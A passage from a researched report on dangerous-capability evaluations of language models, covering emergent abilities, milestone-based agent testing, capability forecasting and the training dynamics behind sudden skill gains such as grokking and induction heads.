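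Four people with language models completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without them, so the models were no help on the all-or-nothing score. But the researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with language models was ahead on 21 of them. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

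The two results don't contradict each other, because a comparison of four successes with five is very imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from a quarter of the success rate to 2.6 times as much. The step-level results use far more of the data and suggest a modest benefit. They are more useful to a developer that wants a sign of danger well below the threshold.

Partial credit can also mislead, because an average can hide a jump in the weakest step. In the trial, people had trouble with molecular cloning, partly because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Suppose a model gets each of the first 31 steps of a task right 99% of the time, but the 32nd only 2% of the time. Its average score is 96%, and it completes the whole task about 1.5% of the time. If its success rate on the last step then rises to 90%, its average rises by less than three points, to 99%,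 but it completes the task 66% of the time. To notice such a jump, a developer would have to track each step separately and watch the weakest most closely.

Testers can use milestones to assess long tasks that an AI agent carries out by itself, such as breaking into a network or setting up its own infrastructure. Phuong and colleagues introduced a method that starts the agent at each milestone, with the earlier steps already done for it, and tests whether it can get to the next. This shows how the agent performs on late steps even if it never reaches them by itself.

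But how the results combine depends on what a failure costs, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out. Let B be the number of attempts an agent can make, with each try at a single milestone counting as one, and let k be the number of milestones, each with a small success probability p. The chance of completing the task is approximately

- B × p^k, if every failure sends the agent back to the start
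- (B × p)^k / k!, if the agent keeps all the progress it has made

These approximations hold when success is rare, but keeping progress makes a large difference outside that range too. Suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent has 100 attempts in total, each with a 5% chance of passing the current milestone. If the agent has to start again after every failure, it will complete the task about 0.06% of the time. If it keeps its progress, like an intruder who stays inside a network after a failed command, it will complete the task 74% of the time.

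When the agent keeps its progress, its success rate still rises steeply, but at a much lower level of skill. With a 1% chance of passing each milestone per attempt, the persistent agent would complete the task only about 2% of the time, but raising that chance to 5% would make success frequent. A small test could miss this improvement, because an agent at the 5% level, given ten attempts at each of the four milestones, would still fail every attempt in 13% of such tests.

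Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, from such a record of 40 failures, a developer could conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in up to 169 attempts, if failure erases all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only up to 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent never does better in the real world than it did from the prepared positions, which the test does not check.

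### Tests that stand in for whole projects

Most dangerous capability evaluations test knowledge or short exercises rather than the harmful project itself, and these scores can rise long before anyone can complete a project. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and computer-based exercises from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, where people had to handle cells and equipment, the number who finished did not differ significantly between those with and without access to language models. The comparison is rough because the participants, tasks and models differed, but it fits Anthropic's experience that passing its quick biology tests did not establish whether a model's risk was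 high.

A knowledge test can therefore give early warning, but it can't show where the threshold is. Someone has to judge how a score translates into success at the project. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers asked experts to do this for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges ranked by how long the first human team took to solve them. The experts estimated how likely a cybercrime group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully with a model that could solve a given challenge, assuming a 25% chance without any model. Several said that two of the challenges were on a different level, and that a model able to solve them could make attackers significantly more likely to succeed. If they are right, the danger could rise sharply where the benchmark score rises only a little, but this is a judgement, and nobody has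 measured how the two are related.

### When the all-or-nothing score is the right one

When a task causes harm only if every step succeeds, the probability of harm follows the steep curve, even if the underlying skills improve gradually. Calling that jump a "mirage" wrongly suggests that nothing important happened. Hu and colleagues similarly object that a smoother measure doesn't explain why the score people care about rose so suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure depends on what people value, and that those judgements could also have thresholds.

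How many steps the model must get right depends on who is using it. A skilled attacker might need help with only 8 of the 32 steps. At 90% per step, the model would get all eight right 43% of the time, compared with 3% for all 32. An attacker who can recognise a mistake and ask again does better still, because one mistake no longer ruins the whole attempt. A model can therefore be dangerous in an expert's hands while it is still useless to a novice, and a test that has the model do every step by itself will detect that danger too late.

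The rebuttal is useful to developers because it shows where to look for early signs. But a smooth measure gives warning only if someone chose it beforehand and knew what it implied. Wei and colleagues had already looked at six BIG-Bench tasks on which smaller models scored near chance, and found that the probability those models gave to the correct answer was already rising. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* says this did not let them predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

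Someone looking back over dozens of measures can often find one that rose smoothly, or one that jumped. BIG-Bench offers nearly 90,000 combinations of task, measure and model family, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some would show a jump by chance.

Even the right measure has to be converted into a success rate for the whole task. If mistakes were independent, a model that gets 95% of steps right would succeed at a 16-step task 44% of the time but at a 64-step task only 4% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that mistakes aren't independent, and nobody knows exactly how many steps a real attack has. Using gradual progress to forecast success at one hazardous task is therefore harder than showing afterwards that the progress was gradual.

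### Tipping points that survive a change of score

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) offers direct evidence that scoring doesn't fully explain why abilities seem sudden. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies throughout training, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, the three models followed nearly the same curves.

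On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in each language, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

They repeated the analysis for the two exams with continuous measures, and the tipping point stayed where it was. A shortage of questions can't easily explain the tipping point either, since MMLU has 14,042, enough to detect an average score about one percentage point above chance.

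Du and colleagues also dispute how Schaeffer and colleagues interpreted the Brier score. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option scores 1.5 on average, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Both are guessing, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 only means that the model has become less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues calculate that, on the four tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues saw smooth progress, only the largest model did better than a model that gives every option equal confidence. This result depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

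They raise a similar problem with studies that track the probability a model gives to the correct answer. That probability can rise because the model is getting better at writing plausible answers in general, which makes wrong answers more probable too. A rise therefore doesn't show that the model has become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, which is the ability that matters.

The tipping points make extrapolation hard, because a developer whose models are all above the critical loss would see no result better than guessing, whichever of these measures it used. The Brier score does improve before the tipping point, but only towards 0.75, the score of a model that knows nothing about the questions. After the tipping point, scores climbed gradually, so a developer that tested often enough could still have caught the rise early if it had set its alarm just above chance. The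 critical loss of 2.2 is of little use to anyone else, since loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into pieces. Du and colleagues also say there is no guarantee that larger models will have new tipping points.

### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, contrasts the findings of Du and colleagues with those of Schaeffer and colleagues and does not simply side with either.

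The survey also covers a study of over 5,000 models on public leaderboards, which found no sharp transition on any of 12 common benchmarks. The study describes this pattern as "gradual emergent abilities". The result is reassuring because the study covers far more models than the 2022 papers did. But these benchmarks contain questions of varying difficulty, so a model could suddenly become able to answer one kind of question without its total score changing much. Combining many different models can also hide jumps that happen at a different scale in each.

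Some recent work treats the two positions as compatible. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) discusses both PassUntil and the idea that an ability begins at a certain loss as steps towards better forecasts. If developers can predict a model's loss and know the loss at which an ability begins, they can predict when scores will start to rise. This is harder for dangerous abilities because developers usually learn that critical value only after a model has passed it.

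Others think the argument about scores misses the point. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, holds that new abilities come from the combined behaviour of many simple parts, which makes it practically impossible to predict when a given ability will appear. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that sudden gains on benchmarks have little to do with emergence as scientists use the word elsewhere. For them, emergence means that a system has reorganised in a way that allows a simpler description, and this reorganisation need not be abrupt. For the timing of tests, the distinction is mostly a question of vocabulary, since a model can cross a danger threshold between two assessments whether or not its internal organisation has changed.

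*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same small networks many times, changing only the random numbers used in training. On tasks such as adding longer numbers than those in the training examples, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill well and one that had not. To check whether the scoring caused this split, the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst single piece of its answer, and the two groups remained. The average over many runs can improve smoothly with size simply because more of them succeed. A company that trains its largest model only once could not use that average to predict which group the model will be in.

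## Can gains on one hazardous task be forecast?

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework relied on forecasts to give staff time to prepare, and any developer that sets a buffer needs some idea of how much its next model will gain. The developer has to predict when its models will become able to do a particular hazardous task, which is much harder than predicting their average score over many tasks.

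### Why an average is smoother than its parts

Suppose a developer tests its models on ten tasks, and each task switches from 0% to 100% at one exact amount of effective compute.

| Effective compute (start = 1) | Task that switches on | Average of all ten | Score on the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correcting spelling | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | Translating a letter | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | Summarising a report | 30% | 0% |
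| 8 | School arithmetic | 40% | 0% |
| 16 | Answering trivia | 50% | 0% |
| 32 | Writing a short program | 60% | 0% |
| 64 | Breaking into a server | 70% | 100% |
| 128 | Drafting a contract | 80% | 100% |
| 256 | Planning an experiment | 90% | 100% |
| 512 | Proving a theorem | 100% | 100% |

The average gains ten points with every doubling, so a developer at 32 units could correctly forecast 70% for the next doubling without knowing which task would account for the gain. Four tasks remain at that point. If the developer has no idea of their order, the break-in has a one in four chance of coming next and a one in two chance of coming within the next fourfold increase. The developer can't improve on these odds by looking at the break-in score, because it was zero on every earlier test.

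More tasks would make the average even smoother. With a hundred tasks, success at the break-in would add only one point. But the average stays smooth only if models begin to succeed at the tasks at different scales. If several tasks depended on the same missing skill, such as noticing one's own mistakes, a model that acquired it would begin to succeed at all of them at once, and the average would jump too.

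Real benchmarks show a similar contrast. David Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench found that training compute could predict the overall score but not the scores on individual tasks, according to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often single tasks misbehave. They went back to 46 tasks from a project by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had found clearer trends in averages over dozens of benchmarks than in single ones. For each task, they checked whether the scores followed a simple curve:

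task score = a × e^(c × x) + b

Here x is a model's perplexity, and a, b and c are constants for the task. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted the formula closely. On the other 28, as models got better at predicting text, scores fell, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The 39% probably understates how regular the tasks are. Scores on some of the tasks that shot up may follow an S-curve, which is regular but hard to extrapolate from its flat part. A task can also seem to have no trend because the models tested are too alike. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions in one group of models, but a visible one in another group with a wider range of loss. On a set of commonsense questions, scores rose steadily in one project and went up and down in another, although both trained models on the same collection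 of text. The two projects differed in details such as the number of answer options. A developer that changes the format of a hazardous test between two models may therefore lose the trend it was relying on.

Forecasts are more reliable when a developer bases them on its own smaller models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. A developer can't rely on this if it changes the data, for example by adding more code, and better data are one of the main ways to improve a model.

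### Extending the curve from weaker models

The best-known forecast of a single ability is OpenAI's prediction of how well GPT-4 would write code, which it based on much smaller models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) report in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the forecast spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, far more than any of the increases between dangerous capability evaluations. But they also point out that OpenAI was predicting further gains in an ability that had already begun to appear. OpenAI could extrapolate from the smaller models' successes, which isn't possible for a hazardous task that every existing model fails.

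Weaker models can still help if their other scores are informative. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A single factor, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors together for about 97%. With one factor, their method comes down to two steps:

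capability = a + b × log(training compute)

log-odds of success on a task = c + d × capability

The log-odds are the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, so the second line describes an S-curve. Each model family has its own a and b, because some developers get more out of the same compute, and each task has its own c and d. These separate values let researchers fit one curve to models from many developers, with far more data points than the three to five model sizes in a typical family would provide.

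Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict several abilities that others had called emergent. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was already public, so they tested the method by leaving out results they could have looked up, but they also published their formulas in advance so others could check them against later models.

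But estimating c and d for a hazardous task requires models with different success rates on it. If they all score zero, a curve that starts to rise with the next model fits the scores as well as one that starts to rise much later. In addition, the three factors describe common benchmarks, and nobody knows whether they capture as much of the variation in, say, the ability to troubleshoot a virology experiment.

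A well-fitted curve can go out of date. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score a model can reach after post-training, given its pretraining compute. They used models from one period to fit a line that 98% of models should fall below, then checked it against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the line stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, the line kept moving up. For models with 13 billion parameters, its estimated level rose from 3% among the earliest models in the data to 94% among the latest, while on a broad knowledge exam it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the gain may come from training on more text, since models of the same size need not have used the same compute.

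The four stable benchmarks are encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues checked the line only at amounts of compute that both periods had in common. It held for newer models but may not hold for larger ones. One model in fifty is also expected to lie above the line, and the companies that run dangerous capability evaluations are trying to build those models. If post-training improves hacking as it did mathematics, a forecast based on pretraining compute would be too low.

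### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice questions are an easy way to test hazardous knowledge, but their scores are particularly hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to the wrong options. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so the result depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

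Suppose a small model assigns a 30% probability to the right answer and 25%, 25% and 20% to the three wrong ones. It gets the question right. A larger model assigns 40% to the right answer, but it has also learned a common misconception and assigns 45% to one of the wrong answers. It gets the question wrong, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the small model did.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined five model families on twelve benchmarks and calculated how closely scores on each question correlated with training compute. On a set of difficult science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer among everything the model could have written. That proportion fell to 40% when they measured the probability against only the listed options, and fell further when they scored answers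 as simply right or wrong. Using the smoother Brier score did not restore the predictability.

These shifts need not cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. In principle, a developer could forecast the probability of every wrong option separately. There is some hope for this because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together in the same data. However, for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

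Tests that require the model to write a program or break into a practice server avoid this problem because they have no multiple-choice options, but a single mistake can still ruin a long task.

### When the outcome depends on luck

A forecast can also fail because the same training recipe doesn't always produce the same model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* studied small networks that split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and found that the chance of landing in the high group mostly rose gradually with size. A developer that trains only one model of each size can't see that gradual rise. If the chance of a high-scoring model is 20% at one size and 40% at the next, the developer will see a failure followed by a success 32% of the time, which looks like a jump. Both models will fail 48% of the time, and 12% of the time the larger model will fail after the smaller one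 succeeded.

The high group did appear abruptly. In the addition task, no network with fewer than three layers learned to handle longer numbers, but some with three layers did. The typical run succeeded only at a much larger size. Training many small copies could therefore give a warning by revealing a rare success at a size where a single run would probably fail.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. The researchers made 80 copies of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, replaced each copy's final layers with random numbers, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies' scores on the MMLU exam split into two groups, but their general training loss did not. However, the low group scored near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because those models had failed to learn the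 answer format. Retraining part of one pretrained model 80 times also may not produce the same variation as 80 separate pretraining runs. When the model was three times as large, all 80 copies scored at about the level of guessing or above. Luck may therefore matter mainly near the smallest size at which a model can learn a skill, which is also the size at which an early warning would have to appear.

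### Making the ability appear early

Snell and colleagues developed a forecasting method for the hardest case, in which no existing model does better than chance. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task can make the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would, and the more examples the model gets, the smaller that scale is. They measure how the scale changes with the number of examples, then use the trend to estimate the scale at which a model that hasn't been fine-tuned would acquire the ability with only a few examples in its prompt.

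They start with copies of a small model saved at various stages of pretraining, fine-tune each of them on different amounts of data, and fit this formula to the scores:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0), where E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is a copy's pretraining loss, D is the number of examples, and B is roughly the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the ability begins. While L is above E, the second term is zero and the model is guessing. Once L is below E, the score rises linearly as L falls further, with slope A. The researchers fit all the constants together and then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

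In the main test, the researchers fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The forecast loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tasks. To see how far ahead the method could work, they then left out the most advanced copies of the small model. The forecasts still succeeded with less compute than the first successful model had needed: 4.3 times less on MMLU, 3.9 times less on primary-school word problems, 2.3 times less on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times less on commonsense questions.

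Of these four, only the MMLU forecast would have covered Anthropic's old fourfold interval between tests, and none would have covered a sixfold buffer. A forecast could also count as correct and still be wrong by most of a testing interval, because under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found, an error of 0.1 at a loss of about 1.8 corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in compute. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1.

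Snell and colleagues also gave the method one harder test, on a set of programming problems called APPS. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would emerge at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but they had no larger Llama 2 model to check this.

To use the method on a hazardous task, a developer would need training examples. The most informative fine-tuning sets often had only a few hundred, but even that many worked solutions to a dangerous laboratory problem would be hazardous, and so would a model trained on them. The developer would have to keep both under tight security or use a harmless substitute that needs the same skills, such as growing a safe microbe or attacking a practice network. With a substitute, someone would also have to show that models become capable of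 both tasks at about the same scale.

The developer would also need an automatic way to score the results, saved copies of its own models, and enough computing power to fine-tune each copy many times. Even then, the method might not work for long tasks. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when an agent must combine many skills, and that the link between loss and ability may not carry over to models with a very different design or training method. The method forecasts when scores will first rise above chance, which helps the developer decide when to start testing closely. A model may reach the threshold much later, or soon afterwards if scores climb steeply.

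Fine-tuning a model on the hazardous task is worthwhile even if the forecast fails, because it shows what someone who obtained the model's files and a few hundred examples could already do.

### Forecasts that have come due

Some published forecasts of scores on hacking and AI research tests can now be compared with the results. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores that the best AI agents would reach by January 2026. They first extended the trend in how highly users rated the best chatbots, then fitted an S-curve to convert those ratings into test scores. On past results from 38 models, this method had a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points, compared with about 12 for predicting scores directly from training compute.

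The other forecasts come from a survey of 421 respondents that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes the survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The table compares both sets of forecasts on Cybench (hacking challenges), RE-Bench (seven machine-learning research problems) and SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems). On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is the level of human experts.

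| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues, simple tools | Pimpale and colleagues, best tools | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 81% |

Both groups underestimated the hacking score. The survey was 20 points too low, and Pimpale and colleagues were 16 points too low even in their higher forecast. In the earlier example with an alarm at 30% and a threshold at 60%, an error of 20 points would use up two thirds of the 30-point buffer. Both groups overestimated the score on the software problems, which are less directly connected to serious harm, by six or seven points.

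For AI research, the survey forecast was almost exactly right, although the final score covers only five of the seven problems. The statistical forecast was far too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach the experts' level around December 2026, but models did so about a year earlier. That was within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033, but that interval is too wide for a developer to use in scheduling a test. The researchers had warned that their method did not account for the new reasoning models and might be too conservative. The survey's respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model, while the survey was open.

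Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found two likely reasons for the error on Cybench. Some respondents had relied on a general sense that the challenges were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so part of the error may reflect wrong guesses about disclosure rather than capability.

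Survey respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and a risk rating is partly a company's decision. Even so, the respondents did worst on the question closest to the thresholds that matter for safeguards. They did so despite expecting fast progress as a group, with half of them thinking that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

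Many had doubted that models could meaningfully help people with only basic training in biology. Epoch AI cites another study in which expert forecasters and biologists also greatly underestimated how much models would help.

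## Do neural networks learn skills abruptly?

Forecasts of dangerous abilities usually extrapolate from weaker models, so they fail if a skill appears all at once. Researchers have seen small networks learn abruptly, but when they looked inside, they often found earlier progress that the networks' scores did not show. Nobody has established that large models acquire dangerous skills in the same way.

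### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on half the entries in a division table and tested it on the other half. The table used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, in this case at 97. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the unseen entries until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late change from memorising to generalising "grokking".

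The delay is longer with less training data. On another table, where the network saw 25% to 30% of the entries, removing one percentage point of the training data lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose closer together in time.

A year later, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) showed what the network does during the delay. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of all possible pairs. By the end of training, it represented each number as a rotation around a circle, combined the two rotations and read off the answer. It did this at five different frequencies.

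Once they knew the finished method, they looked for it in earlier copies of the network. They removed everything except the five frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss, which shows how well the rotation method works by itself. They also removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples, which shows how much the network still relies on memorization. The table gives the stages they found, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

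| Epochs | Pairs in the training data | Unseen pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Network learns the answers | Wrong | Memorised answers only |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Right | Still wrong | Rotation method gradually forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Right | Suddenly right | Memorised answers disappear |

The score jumped only after the network had learned the rotation method. Weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks a network's parameters, then removed the memorised answers, because the method produced the same answers with smaller parameters.

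Grokking also depends on how researchers set up the training. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced it in models trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in models trained on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data there was no gap between the loss on seen and unseen pairs, but both losses still fell sharply partway through training. The long delay is therefore avoidable, though the steep improvement may remain.

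### Progress that even the loss does not show

Smoother scores, which Schaeffer and colleagues recommended for revealing hidden progress, fail to do so on a puzzle called sparse parity. The network sees a string of zeros and ones and has to tell whether the number of ones at a few secret positions is odd or even. If 3 of 50 positions count, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A network that relies on two of the right positions and ignores the third still answers correctly only half the time, so its score doesn't show that it has found two of them.

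Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this puzzle. Most showed no visible improvement for a long time, and then their error fell rapidly. Two results suggest that training doesn't just search at random until it finds the right positions. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same parameters also took about the same time, even though they saw different examples.

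Their mathematical analysis suggests that the network makes steady progress instead. Each training step slightly strengthens the parameters connected to the right positions, but this doesn't affect the error or the loss until late in training. For one idealised network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more for almost all of the time before the network solves the puzzle. Loss is already a continuous measure, so in this case the progress could be seen only by looking inside the network.

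Few real tasks are this unforgiving, and the plateau also depends on the network's design. With two of the designs that Barak and colleagues tried, the error fell steadily from the start.

### Sudden changes inside language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Components called attention heads let them use information from earlier tokens. Some of these, called induction heads, continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

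Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They measured how well a model used earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. Before the rise, the probability a model gave the correct token was typically less than 1.2 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th, and afterward it was about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed during this rise.

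To test whether the heads caused the change, Olsson and colleagues altered the network so that a single layer could form an induction head, which normally takes two. One-layer models then became good at using earlier text, which they otherwise never became, and deeper models learned to use it sooner. Removing the heads from small models with only attention layers eliminated almost all of the ability. But for the large models, they had only 15 saved copies from each training run and did no removal tests. With so few points in time, the heads and the ability appearing together is weaker evidence that the heads caused the ability.

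A second case is grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, from three different random starting points. Each time, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of this fall, some attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Both changes remained abrupt when the researchers used continuous measures.

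When Chen and colleagues penalised the attention pattern throughout training, the more complex grammatical abilities did not appear, so the pattern was a necessary step towards them as well as an early sign. But among normally trained models, those with a stronger pattern did not tend to have better grammatical abilities. An observer could have used the pattern to predict that the abilities were about to appear, but not how good the model would become.

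Improvement on an easier task can also be an early sign, and anyone can test for it without access to the model's internals. Chen and colleagues point to a BIG-Bench task that asks for a checkmate in one move. Only large models could find the move, but among smaller models, the ability to propose legal moves improved steadily with size.

### When separate facts join up

An ability might also appear suddenly because a model has learned enough separate facts to connect them. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) studied this with an invented language of 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A sentence could be grammatical but give a thing a property that its class didn't allow, as a sentence about a walking telephone would in English.

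A small language model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects to always doing so. Shortly afterwards it suddenly improved at two narrower tasks, unscrambling sentences and writing sentences from given words, because the general rules it had learned made both easier.

The model took much longer to learn which properties belonged to which things. Lubana and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, which describes how scattered connections join into a network. Suppose the training text says that a man walks, that a man is tall and that a lawyer is tall. A model can follow the chain from lawyer to tall to man to walks, and infer that a lawyer can walk. With few known pairs, most chains are short and break off. Past a critical number of pairs, most things and properties belong to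 one large cluster. If the pairs are random, this number is approximately

critical number of pairs ≈ √(number of things × number of properties)

With 100 things and 10,000 properties, there are a million possible pairs, but the large cluster starts to form with about 1,000 of them. Four times as many properties would require twice as many pairs. In the experiments, adding properties did delay the transition.

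If this carries over to science texts, a model could learn thousands of separate facts about materials and techniques, then become able to combine them over a short stretch of further training. But percolation predicts that the large cluster grows continuously from almost nothing, so frequent tests could catch the rise even though it is steep.

### How many small steps make a smooth curve

If skills arrive suddenly, why does loss fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not. Some skills help to predict text often and others rarely. Networks learn the most useful ones first, and the frequency of the k-th skill follows a power law:

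frequency of skill k ∝ k^−(a+1)

Here a is a positive constant. Suppose that each skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, and that each piece of text needs only one skill. A model with the first n skills then has extra loss only on text that needs the others. To find how much, one adds up the frequencies of all the skills after n, which an integral approximates well:

loss left ∝ ∫ from n to ∞ of k^−(a+1) dk = n^−a / a

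The loss that remains after a network learns n skills, above the minimum that even a model with every skill would have, is therefore proportional to n^−a. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and this loss follows a power law in size, as it does in real models. If each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, a skill that appears half as often needs twice as much text.

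For a family of public language models called Pythia, Michaud and colleagues estimated a at about 0.083. The table uses this value.

| Skills learned | Text needed (10 skills = 1) | Loss left (10 skills = 100%) | Share of that loss removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 12 | 83% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 147 | 68% | 0.008% |
| 10,000 | 1,770 | 56% | 0.0008% |

Each skill is a sudden step, but by the thousandth the steps are far too small to see in the loss.

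Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in an artificial case by training networks on 500 parity puzzles at once, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

The evidence from real text is mixed. When the researchers compared Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size. More often it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if those tokens need several skills. The researchers also tried to measure how often the smallest model used each skill. The frequency of the kth most common skill fell as k to the power −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, but the estimate had an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and acknowledge that a smooth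 process might be a simpler explanation.

Later theories keep parts of the model and change others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the benefit of larger networks well but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses percolation to derive the power law in skill frequencies, which Michaud and colleagues had assumed. But it describes networks as learning many skills gradually and in parallel, so loss could fall smoothly without networks learning any skill suddenly.

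### When one step would matter on a hazardous task

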